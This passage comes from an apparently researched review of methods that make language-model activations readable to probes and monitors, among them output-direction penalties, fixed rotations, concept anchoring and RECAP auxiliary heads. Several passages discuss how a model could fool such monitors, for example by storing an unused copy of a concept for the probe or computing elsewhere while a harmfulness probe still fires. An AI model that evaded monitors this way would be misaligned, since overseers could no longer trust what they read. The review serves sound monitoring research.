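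In ordinary models, attention's additions lie between 75° and 96° from the final prediction at all twelve layers. The MLP's additions stay near 85° for most of the network, then fall to about 55° over the last four layers. On average, the token that the model finally predicts becomes the top choice at layer 9.2 and remains so. At 39% of positions, this happens only at the last layer.

The model's last layers mostly add the answer to the stream instead of rotating the middle layers' content onto the output directions, and much of the earlier content stays where it was. Oskin fitted the best possible rotation from the stream at layer 8 to the stream at layer 11, and it explained only 38% of the change. The stream also grew to 1.74 times its length, which a rotation cannot do.

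Angles near 90° are weak evidence by themselves, because two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. An addition at a right angle to the final prediction may also still affect the unembedding's output by favouring other tokens, although the paper sometimes suggests otherwise. But other work also finds that the output occupies a small part of the space. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the residual stream is organised relative to the prediction direction in every model it examines. On tightly constrained prompts, the part of the stream that the unembedding can use has fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands.

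Effective dimensions, a measure that Oskin also relies on, count how many directions the activations at a layer really use. The formula is the participation ratio

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal directions. Four directions with equal variance give a PR of 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the PR is 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates. In the ordinary models, the PR averages about 24 over the first seven layers and reaches 70 or more in the last layer.

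### Why attention works away from the output

Oskin explains the right angles by how attention works. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of vectors called values, which come from that token and the ones before it. When the model has to predict "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat", the values at "cat" and "sat" could carry the predictions made at those positions, which are "sat" and "on". Averaging them in would then raise the scores of these two wrong answers. If the values lie at right angles to the output directions, attention can move information between tokens without mixing earlier predictions into the current one.

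To test this, Oskin rotated the values in trained models slightly toward the output directions, let attention average them as usual, and compared the rise in loss with that from a random rotation of the same size. At 10°, rotating toward the output raised the loss 64 times as much as the random rotation, with a range of 38 to 82 across five models. At 20°, it raised the loss 84 times as much. In a control where each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging across tokens, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14. The damage therefore comes from averaging output-directed values across tokens.

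The control makes this the most convincing experiment in the paper, though the ratios look more dramatic than they are. A random rotation of 10° does very little harm, so almost any real damage is many times greater. At 40°, where the random rotation also hurts the model, the ratio drops to 16. The experiment doesn't fully explain the geometry either. An MLP has no mixing to protect against, yet in layers 1 to 7 its additions lie about as far from the output as attention's do (84.5° against 84.9° on average). Oskin infers that the MLP writes there because it works on content that attention has already put there, which is plausible but not tested in the paper.

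### Pressing every layer toward the output

Rotating the values of a finished model shows that this model depends on their arrangement. A model trained from the start under pressure toward the output might learn another arrangement that works equally well. Oskin therefore tested two versions of a training penalty on every layer whose provisional prediction differs from the final one.

The first version compares probability distributions:

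L_KL = (α / L) · Σₗ mean over positions of D_KL(p ‖ pₗ)

p is the model's final distribution over the next token, pₗ is the distribution that the output head would give after layer l, and L is the number of layers. D_KL again measures the gap between p and pₗ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats p as fixed in this term, so the penalty pulls the intermediate predictions toward the final one and not the reverse. LayerSkip's early-exit loss is similar, but it compares each layer's prediction with the actual next token and gives later layers more weight, whereas this penalty weights all layers equally.

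The angle between the residual stream in the middle of the network and the final prediction was 75° in the ordinary model and fell to 15° as α rose from 0.1 to 10. Performance got worse with each increase in α. Perplexity rose from 19 to 28, an increase in loss of about 0.39 nats, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell from 27% to 14%.

The second version penalises only the angle:

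L_angle = (α / L) · Σₗ mean over positions of (cos(angle between zₗ and z) − cos θₗ)²

The vectors z and zₗ hold the token scores from the last layer and from layer l, each with its mean subtracted, and θₗ is the target angle for layer l. Oskin set every target to 0° to press every layer toward the output.

The angle penalty is easier to satisfy than the distribution penalty, because a layer can satisfy it without being as confident as the last layer. Suppose the final scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. A middle layer with scores of 1, 0 and −1 points in the same direction, so its angle penalty is zero. But its probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so its distribution penalty would be about 0.12 nats.

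Eight of the fifteen models trained with the angle penalty finished training, and six were usable. Those six averaged a perplexity of 19.5 and a LAMBADA accuracy of 25.8%, within the range of the ordinary models. With the distribution penalty at the same strength, the figures were 22.0 and 19.1%. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would conclude that the angle penalty does not harm a usable model.

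The models' internal computations had changed considerably, however. Oskin split the final score of the predicted token into the contributions of each sublayer. In ordinary models, the MLPs together contribute about +255 and attention contributes almost nothing. In the six models under pressure, the MLPs contributed +9,103 on average and attention −8,113, leaving about 1,000. The final normalisation then brought the scores back to an ordinary size. The mixing argument may explain this. Attention still has to average across tokens, which blurs the prediction if its values must lie along the output directions. The model can compensate by having attention lower the answer's score while the MLPs raise it more strongly. Attention's additions did end up about 150° from the final prediction, so they mostly opposed it.

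The middle of the network also became narrower. Effective dimensions over the first seven layers fell from about 25 to an average of 14, with individual models between 9 and 21. Oskin argues that studies of early exit should report this number, since perplexity and the benchmarks do not reveal the change. This seems sensible, as the measurement takes little compute. But the fall was measured in models trained with the angle penalty, while early-exit methods such as LayerSkip use a loss much closer to the distribution penalty. The paper therefore doesn't establish that LayerSkip also narrows the middle layers.

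The narrower middle makes it more plausible that output pressure displaces other content, such as whether a request is harmful, but does not establish it. Effective dimensions measure how evenly the variance is spread, and a probe can read a direction with little variance. A layer with variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another has only 1.02 effective dimensions, but a probe can still score perfectly if harmful and harmless prompts separate cleanly along the weaker direction. Oskin fitted no probe for harmfulness, deception or any other safety property, so it is unknown whether the pressed models lost anything a monitor needs.

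### Separating the network into two phases

If ordinary models do better when their middle layers work in directions away from the output, a developer might try to enforce that arrangement with a sharp boundary. Oskin kept the angle penalty but set the target to 90° for layers 0 to 5 and 0° for layers 6 to 11. This pushes the first half of the network, which the paper calls the concept phase, to keep its content at right angles to the prediction, and the second half to point at it.

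With the penalty alone, this mostly failed. Six of eight training runs diverged, one of them after training steadily through 80% of the schedule. Oskin counts the other two as usable, with perplexities of 20.6, which is close to ordinary, and 33.0. But among the ordinary models, Oskin classed runs with perplexities from 21.6 upward as unusable, so by that standard only one of the eight succeeded.

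Both finished models met the target angles almost exactly, but they differed in effective dimension. The better one used a reasonable number of directions in the early layers, while the worse one used about two in layers 0 to 3. The penalty specifies an angle but not how many directions the model should keep for computation. Discarding most directions is an easy way to keep the rest at right angles to the output, and the damage doesn't show up in the penalty.

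Oskin then inserted a fixed rotation into the residual stream between the two phases. The rotation never changes during training and doesn't depend on the input. Its simplest form, which the paper calls sparse, takes the coordinates two at a time and turns each pair by a quarter circle:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The activation (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. The dense form does the same in a randomly chosen coordinate system, so it mixes all 768 coordinates:

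R = Qᵀ R₉₀ Q

R₉₀ is the pairwise quarter turn and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinate system without changing any lengths or angles.

The two-phase layout was much easier to train with a rotation. The table gives averages over the usable runs, except in the third row, which shows the two finished models.

| Training | Usable runs | Perplexity | LAMBADA (%) | Effective dimensions, layers 0–6 |
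|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 19.2 | 26.6 | 24 |
| Every layer pressed toward the output (angle penalty) | 6 of 15 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 14 |
| Two phases, penalty alone | 2 of 8 | 20.6 and 33.0 | 23.7 and 16.1 | 4 to 22 |
| Two phases, dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 19.3 | 25.7 | 54 |
| Two phases, sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30 |

According to Oskin, the penalty alone requires the model to find a stable set of directions away from the output while also holding its content there under pressure. The rotation supplies the directions, so the model only has to hold its content in them. The rotation doesn't produce the answer by itself. The best-fitting rotation still explains only about 38% of the change across the boundary, as in the ordinary models, and the later layers add the rest.

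The sparse rotation seems to be gentler because the network can almost undo it. It only reorders coordinates and flips signs, so the weights on either side can compensate by relabelling the coordinates. When Oskin tried to reverse each rotation by rescaling and shifting individual coordinates, a relative error of 0.05 remained for the sparse form and 0.34 for the dense one. The dense rotation gave the concept phase nearly twice as many effective dimensions without improving performance, which is another reason not to read the fall from 25 to 14 as a loss of ability.

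The comparison with ordinary training is less secure than the one with the penalty alone. Four of the nine ordinary models failed, which is a lot for such a small and well-studied design. Oskin cites earlier work on the same model and data in which about one run in ten diverged early in training, and attributes the higher rate here to a recipe without the usual stabilising techniques. A better recipe might remove most of the advantage. There were also few runs. If ordinary training and the sparse rotation had the same underlying failure rate, all four failures among the eighteen runs would still be in ordinary models about 4% of the time. The rotated models also trained with the two-phase penalty, so the results don't show whether the rotation alone would make ordinary training more reliable.

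The averages leave out failed runs, so they describe only models that trained successfully. A developer planning one very expensive training run would care at least as much about the chance of failure.

The two-phase layout gives a monitor a known boundary. A probe at layer 5 would read activations that training has kept apart from the next-token prediction, whereas early exit pushes the two together. But the angle to the output doesn't show what content the first half contains, or whether the model has finished computing it by the boundary.

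### Coordinates that depend on the random seed

Oskin trained 25 models with 13 different rotations, and the choice of rotation made no visible difference to their LAMBADA accuracies, which ranged from 22.6% to 28.7%. The same freedom exists in ordinary models. To show this, Oskin aligned two models trained from different random seeds by their output directions, then compared the directions in which they hold the same concepts. These were 89.7° apart on average, about as far as random directions would be (91.4°). Repeating the measurement within a single model gave a difference of only about 20°.

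A probe fitted to one of these models would therefore be useless on the other, even though both have the same architecture, data and performance. Tsatsos's frozen probes kept working on later versions of a model because those versions had inherited its coordinates.

The coordinates also rotate from layer to layer within one model. Oskin found that concept directions turn together, by about 29° at each layer. A single rotation, fitted to general activations and not to the concepts, predicted the concepts' positions at the next layer with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they stayed still. A probe moved up one layer would lose little, since the cosine of 29° is 0.87, but the rotations can accumulate. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction where it starts to form with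 its direction where it has settled. The two were almost perpendicular in 15.4% of the 493 cases.

Researchers normally fit a new probe for every model and layer. But if a model performs equally well in any coordinate system, a developer could choose one before training and have every model use it.

### Choosing the basis before training

Oskin tested this by drawing a random set of 768 perpendicular axes for each run, called the basis B, and adding a loss term that rewards the first six layers for organising their activations along it. The two-phase penalty and the rotation stayed in place. If x is the normalised activation that a layer reads, then y = Bᵀx gives its coordinates along the chosen axes. The loss comes from

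Mᵢⱼ = average of yᵢ · yⱼ

Pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / √(Mᵢᵢ · Mⱼⱼ)

L_frame = sum of Pᵢⱼ² over layers 0 to 5 and all pairs i ≠ j

Pᵢⱼ behaves like a correlation. It is 0 when the coordinates along axes i and j vary independently around zero, and 1 or −1 when they are proportional. The loss is therefore smallest when the coordinates along different chosen axes are uncorrelated in this sense.

A model can lower simpler losses without reducing the overlap between axes. The most obvious such loss divides the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of M by the sum of all its squared entries. Suppose there are three axes, each with Mᵢᵢ = 1, and the only overlap is M₂₃ = 0.5. The ratio is then 0.5/3.5, or 0.14. If the model makes its activations vary far more along axis 1, so that M₁₁ = 100, the ratio falls to 0.00005, although axes 2 and 3 overlap as much as before. Oskin's loss scales every pair separately, so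 it stays at 0.5 in both cases.

Combining all six layers into one measurement also fails, because the model can align the one or two easiest layers and ignore the others. A third mistake is to choose the network's own coordinate axes as the target. The sparse rotation only swaps these axes and flips their signs, so activations organised along them stay that way. A test comparing activations before and after the rotation would therefore show no difference, whatever the model had learned. Using random axes as the target avoids this problem.

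Seven of eight models trained successfully and adopted the basis. Depending on the layer and the run, the remaining overlap between axes was 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in other bases. To check that one dominant direction did not produce this result, Oskin removed the five largest directions, and the overlap was still about four times smaller. LAMBADA accuracy was 26.5%, the same as for ordinary models. Perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5, which is an increase in loss of about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.39 nats for the distribution penalty at its strongest. The alignment holds for the normalised activations that the layers read, but in the raw residual stream, which probes often use, it is strongest in the first three layers.

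Oskin's loss rewards axes that don't overlap but has no term for what they represent, so we can know the basis without knowing what each axis means. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the products of the two coordinates add up to zero at layer 10, at layer 20 and after the turn, so the loss is zero each time. But harmfulness lies along neither axis at layer 10, along the first at layer 20, and along the second after the turn.

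Oskin suggests that models trained in a shared basis could be compared directly, without aligning them first. The experiments don't test this, because each run had its own random basis. It is also doubtful, since two models could use the same axes for different content, or spread one concept over a hundred axes. The paper also suggests that a developer could choose a basis for its interpretability, but choosing the axes doesn't determine what they represent, and to make axis 1 represent deception, the developer has to supply examples of deception.

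### Tying labelled concepts to chosen directions

Sparse Concept Anchoring uses such examples to assign a meaning to a direction in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) developed it in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The inputs were colours, each compressed to four or five numbers, and the concept to anchor was red.

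The main term applies only to examples with the label "red":

L_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

Here ẑ is the compressed activation, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction chosen for red, in this case (1, 0, 0, 0). The term is 0 when the activation points exactly along v, 0.5 when it is 60° away and 1 when it is at right angles. For a concept that needs more than one direction, such as hue, which forms a circle, a variant confines labelled examples to a chosen set of axes and lets training arrange them within it:

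L_subspace = sum of ẑᵢ² over every axis i outside the chosen set

A separate term applies to all examples and keeps their activations from bunching together by pushing apart only near-duplicates. The penalty for each pair is its cosine raised to the 100th power, which is 0.37 for a cosine of 0.99 and almost zero for a cosine of 0.9.

The method needs very few labels. About 83 of 96,064 training examples were labelled "red", and the labelling was deliberately unreliable, with pure red receiving its label only 8% of the time. All 60 training runs still produced the intended layout.

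Fraser and Wielopolski then tested whether the network used the anchored direction, which a probe alone could not have shown. They removed the component along v from every activation:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v) v

The error in reconstructing red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red came out as middle grey, while lime, cyan and purple came out as before. Deleting the weights that write to and read from the first axis was less precise, because it damaged cyan as much as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and training had not prevented the network from placing it at the other end of the same axis.

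To reserve the axis for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all examples away from it early in training, before the anchor draws red back. Deleting the weights then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the other colours intact. That was the best of 60 runs, however, and the precision of the deletion varied considerably among them. The method also needed hand-tuned schedules to change the weight of each term during training, as they found no fixed values that worked.

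A common objection to training on a model's internal activations is that it teaches the model to hide what it represents. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, an essay about the same experiments, replies that anchoring never penalises the model for representing red and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. This is a fair answer for the attraction term, and it distinguishes anchoring from training that punishes a model whenever a probe detects something. But the attraction term also doesn't penalise a second copy of red elsewhere, so a network could lower the loss by storing an unused copy along the anchor and computing with the other.

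The autoencoder has little opportunity to do this because everything it reconstructs must pass through four or five numbers. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, its residual stream carries information past any layer, and its attention can retrieve that information from earlier tokens. Fraser and Wielopolski list bypass through the residual stream as an open question, along with which layer to choose and how many concepts a model can accommodate before its performance suffers.

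Fraser has since begun to test the method on transformers. *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a page on the research funding site Manifund, includes progress reports on small models that learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Here the label applies to a whole equation and doesn't mark which token is red. This resembles the labels a developer could realistically get for a language model, where someone might mark a passage as deceptive without identifying the words responsible.

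In the first experiment, the anchor attracted red as planned, but it also attracted all the other colours. Adding a repulsive term to reserve the direction reduced this. Fraser also replaced the average over all tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on whichever token is already closest to the anchor. The pull then settled on the red token, even though Fraser had not specified its position. Accuracy at mixing colours hardly changed. The main experiments used anchoring well below the strength at which Fraser found that it starts to reduce accuracy.

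These results show that red is readable along the chosen direction in a small transformer. As of the latest report, Fraser had not yet removed that direction to see whether the model could still mix red, so it is unknown whether the model computes with the anchored copy. Fraser plans to move on later to natural language and safety-relevant targets, with sycophancy as the leading candidate.

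## Auxiliary heads that keep chosen content readable at one layer

Sparse Concept Anchoring fixes the direction along which a model must represent a concept. A looser approach leaves the direction open and requires only that a linear classifier can read the content at a chosen layer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this approach with RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). The developer picks a layer and some content, attaches small linear classifiers (heads) to that layer, and trains them together with the model. Of the methods so far, RECAP most directly tests whether training can put content where a probe reads. It worked in a small model with little downside, but the model seems to have barely used the content stored there.

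### Deep supervision

Attaching classifiers to the middle of a network is an old idea, which researchers call deep supervision. Ordinary training compares only the final output with the right answer, and in the deep networks of the early 2010s the training signal often faded or blew up before it reached the lower layers. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, therefore gave every hidden layer of an image classifier its own small classifier, which had to predict the same label as the output. In simplified form, their loss is

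loss = output loss + Σₘ αₘ · max(0, loss at layer m − γ)

The weight αₘ sets how much layer m's loss counts. Once that loss falls below the threshold γ, its term becomes zero and stops affecting training. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) used a lighter version in GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network that won that year's ImageNet classification contest. They attached classifiers at two points in the middle of the network, weighted their losses by 0.3, and discarded them after training.

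Both groups used the final answer as the target at each layer, to improve final accuracy. LayerSkip's early-exit loss uses the same kind of target, with the next token as the answer. Oskin found that training middle layers toward the final answer can backfire in language models. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) likewise notes that attaching simple classifiers directly to hidden layers can make very deep image networks less accurate.

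*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) is a closer precursor to RECAP. The developer assigns each of several concepts to a particular depth of an image network and adds a classifier for it there, so the middle layers learn content that differs from the final answer. RECAP does this in a language model for monitoring.

### How RECAP trains the model

RECAP minimises the sum of two losses over the model's weights θ and the heads' weights φ:

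L(θ, φ) = L_LM(θ) + w · L_head(h(θ), y; φ)

L_LM is the language-modelling loss, h is the activation at the chosen layer, y is the content the heads must predict, and w is the weight on the heads' loss. Fitting an ordinary probe minimises the second term over φ alone and leaves the model unchanged. In RECAP, the gradient also passes through the heads into the layers below them, so training changes the model to make y easier to read.

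The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Dingeto continued its training on 500 million tokens with two kinds of heads on layer 6. For each of K content words, a presence head predicted whether the word had occurred in the last 64 tokens. An identity head predicted which of these words appeared eight tokens earlier. A program can compute both targets from the text, so the labels are exact and need no manual annotation.

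RECAP grew out of work on natural-language autoencoders, in which one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Dingeto first tried a target that came from the monitored model itself, training the model to make its activations match their reconstructions more closely. At every strength tested, this removed content from the activations, and newly fitted probes could not recover it, even though perplexity did not change. A reconstruction keeps only part of an activation, so the model can improve the match by discarding the rest. It cannot do this with an external target, because it cannot change which words are in the text.

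Dingeto also tested RECAP on small transformers trained from scratch on template stories, where the content at each point is known exactly. In one template, a name, a place and an object appear before the read-out point, and an activity and an ending appear after it. An ordinary model kept the name readable, because the story uses it again later, while the place and the object partly faded. When auxiliary heads were added, newly trained probes read all the chosen content with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads learned nothing about the activity or the ending, because the model had not yet seen them and an auxiliary loss can't supply information that the model has no way of knowing.

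### Why Dingeto tests only with fresh probes

A head and a model that train together could adapt to each other, so the head's success might be weak evidence of what other classifiers can read. Dingeto therefore measures readability only with fresh probes, fitted on one part of the held-out text and tested on another. This is less of a concern for linear heads, because a linear head that works on held-out text is already a working linear probe, and a fresh one should succeed too. Fresh probes are still the only fair way to compare the model with a control that never had heads.

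With 512 target words, the presence heads reached a low training loss, but fresh probes showed that the words had not become readable. The heads had learned to predict "absent" every time, which kept the loss low because most of the words were rare.

A head can greatly reduce its loss by learning only how often a word occurs. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the text windows. A head that always gives it a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats. If it always gives 1% instead, the loss falls by over 90%, to 0.06, even though the head uses no information from the activation. Its AUC is still 0.5 because every window gets the same score, so the AUC would also have revealed the problem.

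Dingeto fixed this by weighting each positive example by one divided by the word's frequency, capped at 100. In the example, the constant answer of 1% now has a loss of about 4.6. The best constant answer is close to 50%, with a loss of about 1.4, and the head can only get a lower loss by telling windows apart. With this weighting, fresh probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 across all 512 words.

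The shortcut can also appear with fewer targets. With 64 words and no balancing, lowering w from 1.0 to 0.3 brought the AUC of the presence targets back to about 0.80, the same as in a model without heads. The identity target in the same run stayed at 100% accuracy. A constant answer helps much less when the choice is between 64 words.

### The cost of readability

The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, including the rise in language-modelling loss over a control model trained without heads on the same text in the same order. This matched control makes the comparison cleaner than LayerSkip's.

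| Target words | Head loss | Weight w | Fresh-probe AUC | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.047 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | +0.064 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | +0.010 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | +0.14 to +0.20 |

The best configuration made 64 words almost perfectly readable while raising the loss by 0.010 nats and perplexity by about 1%. The loss figure is an average over three random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero or three times as large. For 512 words, perplexity rose by 15% to 22%, which is probably too much for a commercial model.

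Dingeto attributes the larger increase in loss to fitting 512 targets into 768 dimensions. That is plausible, but w was also ten times larger for the 512 words than in the other balanced configuration, and the heavier weight may explain some of the difference. Many of the other figures come from single runs and are noisy. As Dingeto lowered w for 64 unbalanced words, the increase in loss went from 0.064 to 0.027 nats, back up to 0.052, and then to −0.003, so differences of a few hundredths of a nat between single runs mean little.

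The method also worked at layer 9, where heads raised the AUC from 0.77–0.79 to 0.95–0.98, again with a penalty of about 0.01 nats. Developers therefore have some choice of which layer to read, at least for content as simple as a word, which attention can copy from an earlier position. A judgement such as whether a request is harmful takes several layers to compute, so heads placed too low might have nothing to expose.

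Only the words that had heads became more readable. In all eight RECAP runs on Pythia-160M, a group of words without heads stayed about as readable as in the control. A fresh probe that checked claims about words ranked 64 to 128, which no head had covered, had an AUC of 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. In the template stories, supervising some of the content made the rest harder to read, and accuracy on it fell from 21–27% to 10–15%. This did not recur in Pythia-160M, but it is a reason to also measure content outside the chosen list.

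For the chosen words, the heads made it possible to check the verbalizer's descriptions against the activation. A verbalizer trained on the RECAP model was right about 44% of the words it named, compared with 6% for one trained on the control. A fresh probe on the RECAP model ranked the true claims above the false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the control. Dingeto could not get the verbalizer's output to match what the probe reads, even with a larger verbalizer or a direct reward for true statements, and recommends relying on the probe.

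### What happens when the heads come off

Developers train models in several stages, and later stages would normally drop the heads. To test whether the content stays readable, Dingeto fine-tuned the RECAP model and the control on 131 million tokens of web text with the language-modelling loss alone, and fitted new probes during the fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC for two groups of target words and the accuracy for the word eight tokens back.

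| Fine-tuning steps without heads | RECAP, presence AUC | RECAP, identity accuracy | Control, presence AUC | Control, identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 99% | 0.77 and 0.80 | 12% |
| 250 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 32% | 0.77 and 0.80 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 and 0.82 | 18% | 0.77 and 0.80 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.79 and 0.81 | 17% | 0.77 and 0.79 | 14% |

After 250 steps of fine-tuning, the model had lost nearly three quarters of its AUC gain over the control. Those steps covered about 16 million tokens, roughly 3% of the text used to train the content into the model. Dingeto fitted new probes each time, so outdated probes did not cause the loss. The change of text did not cause it either, since fine-tuning on unseen text from the original source had the same effect.

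Applying the head loss on every tenth step preserved much of the gain. After 2,000 steps, the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.90, and identity accuracy was 89%. To keep the content readable, a developer would therefore have to keep training with the heads in every later stage, including reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own outputs and the text used to compute the targets keeps changing. Each of these fine-tuning results comes from a single run, and RECAP has not been tested under reinforcement learning.

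### Stored but hardly used

The erosion also suggests that the model was not using the content. If next-token prediction had depended on these words being in the layer 6 activation, training on the language-modelling loss would have kept them there. Dingeto reports a more direct test, in which patching the chosen layer changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003.

The 0.003 figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not state its unit, the patching method or the model. The patch presumably altered only the supervised content, since Gupta and colleagues showed that replacing an entire middle-layer activation can change a model's answer completely. The figure is therefore weak evidence, but it agrees with the erosion. Dingeto draws the same conclusion from it, that RECAP certifies what an activation stores and not what the model uses.

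The training method makes this outcome likely. The gradient from the heads reaches only the chosen layer and those below it, so the head loss never trains the upper layers to read the new content. That content is also of little use to the upper layers. If a prediction depends on whether "harbour" occurred 40 tokens ago, attention can retrieve that from the token itself, and a second copy in the current activation adds nothing. In the template stories, the content that stayed readable without any heads was the name, which the model had to use again.

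*What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews probing studies showing that ordinary models also carry surplus content, but RECAP lets the developer control which content is present and where. This is the weakest of the senses of "moving a computation" set out in the first section. The heads put a readable copy at layer 6, and as far as anyone has measured, the rest of the model kept computing as before.

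A copy that the upper layers don't use may be good enough for some properties but not others. A copy of the words in a text is unlikely to mislead a monitor, since anyone can compare it with the text. But a harmfulness probe could keep detecting harmful requests while the model complied with them more often, as in the models that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned. Making the upper layers depend on the copy would require a different architecture, such as the concept layers covered later.

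### Choosing a target for safety

Dingeto's targets are trivial to compute and have exact labels. Deception has no exact label, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true. A safety team using RECAP to monitor for deception would need a substitute for exact labels.

The easiest content to choose is facts about a conversation that the developer knows from having constructed it. In training data for prompt injection, the developer plants the malicious instruction, so they know which instructions came from the user and which came from a document. Another such fact is whether the user has given or withdrawn permission for an action. These labels are as exact as labels for whether a word is present, and they are much closer to what a monitor needs.

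Labels can also come from running the model twice. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated them without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. This label describes processing in the model that a reader of the transcript cannot see. A linear probe recovered this information from the activations of both unmodified models, but monitors that read a verbalizer's descriptions recovered little of it. The same design could label sycophancy, by checking whether an answer changes when the user states an opinion. Running the model twice doubles the computation for each example. Knowing the right answers also makes it partly possible to guess when a hint mattered, so Denamganaï had to build test sets that removed this shortcut.

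The best available labels for deception probably resemble the transcript labels that Hollinsworth and colleagues used. A head trained on them would learn to recognise the kinds of deception the labellers could identify. Since RECAP did nothing for words outside its list, there is little reason to expect it to expose kinds of deception outside the labels. The head might also learn which words tend to appear in deceptive transcripts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes a check for this memorisation, known as a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to words and see whether a probe learns them just as well.

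Rare content poses a further difficulty, which Dingeto's balancing would not fully solve. Suppose one training passage in 10,000 is deceptive. With the weight for positive examples capped at 100, the deceptive passages together count for only about 1% as much as the rest. The head then has the same problem as the unbalanced word heads, because answering "honest" every time gives a loss of about 0.06. The team would have to add many more deceptive examples or raise the cap, which would make the training signal depend heavily on a few passages.

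The stored-but-unused problem is also more serious for deception than for words. The head loss falls whenever the activation contains a correct judgement about the transcript, whether or not that judgement affects what the model does. A model could therefore meet the target by learning a small text classifier separate from the computation that produces its answers. The probe would then read only that classifier's output, which an external classifier could provide without any change to the model. Labels from paired runs are more promising because they depend on what caused the answer, so a classifier that used only the text would often get them wrong.

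Like anchoring, RECAP at least rewards the model for representing the content and gives it no reason to hide it.

### Targets that need no labels

The future of the text is another free target. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several coming tokens at each position instead of one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) describes the basic design, in which the model computes one activation per position and several heads use it to predict the next n tokens in parallel. The extra heads can come off after training. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) uses an objective of the same kind as RECAP's:

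L = L_next + λ · L_ahead

L_next is the ordinary loss, L_ahead is the loss on the tokens after the next one, and λ sets their relative weight. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists methods that instead predict the order of future tokens, a concept that spans several tokens, or a summary of which words are still to come. The last resembles RECAP's presence target, but it covers words after the current position instead of before it.

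Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, have the model predict its own next activation. Their method, NextLat, trains a small extra network p alongside the transformer. Given the final-layer activation hₜ and the next token xₜ₊₁, the network must predict the next activation:

L_latent = average distance between hₜ₊₁ and p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training treats hₜ₊₁ as fixed in this term, which helps prevent the model from making its activations trivially easy to predict. Another term compares the token predictions produced from the real activations with those produced from the predicted ones.

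The aim is to turn each activation into a belief state, a summary of everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Teoh and colleagues prove that a model would have this property if hₜ gave exactly the right probabilities for the next token, and hₜ plus that token gave exactly hₜ₊₁. Repeating these two steps would generate the whole future from hₜ alone, so hₜ must already contain all the relevant information. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the model can use attention to look up earlier tokens. This is also why RECAP's words faded once the heads were gone.

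Teoh and colleagues measured the effect by training models on simple children's stories, freezing them, and fitting linear probes to predict the tokens from 1 to 20 positions ahead. Probes on NextLat's activations predicted distant tokens best, while the advantage of multi-token prediction shrank quickly with distance. In models of 1.3 billion parameters, predicting one activation ahead raised perplexity on web text from 10.52 to 10.83, a loss increase of about 0.03 nats, without slowing training. Average benchmark accuracy stayed at 58.8%.

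Some evidence also suggests that these models use what they learn to represent. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the same one-step version of NextLat raised accuracy from 33% to 55%. The ordinary model's errors were concentrated in the last equation, where it wrote false arithmetic to reach the target, which suggests that it had not planned far enough ahead. RECAP's heads produced no comparable change in behaviour.

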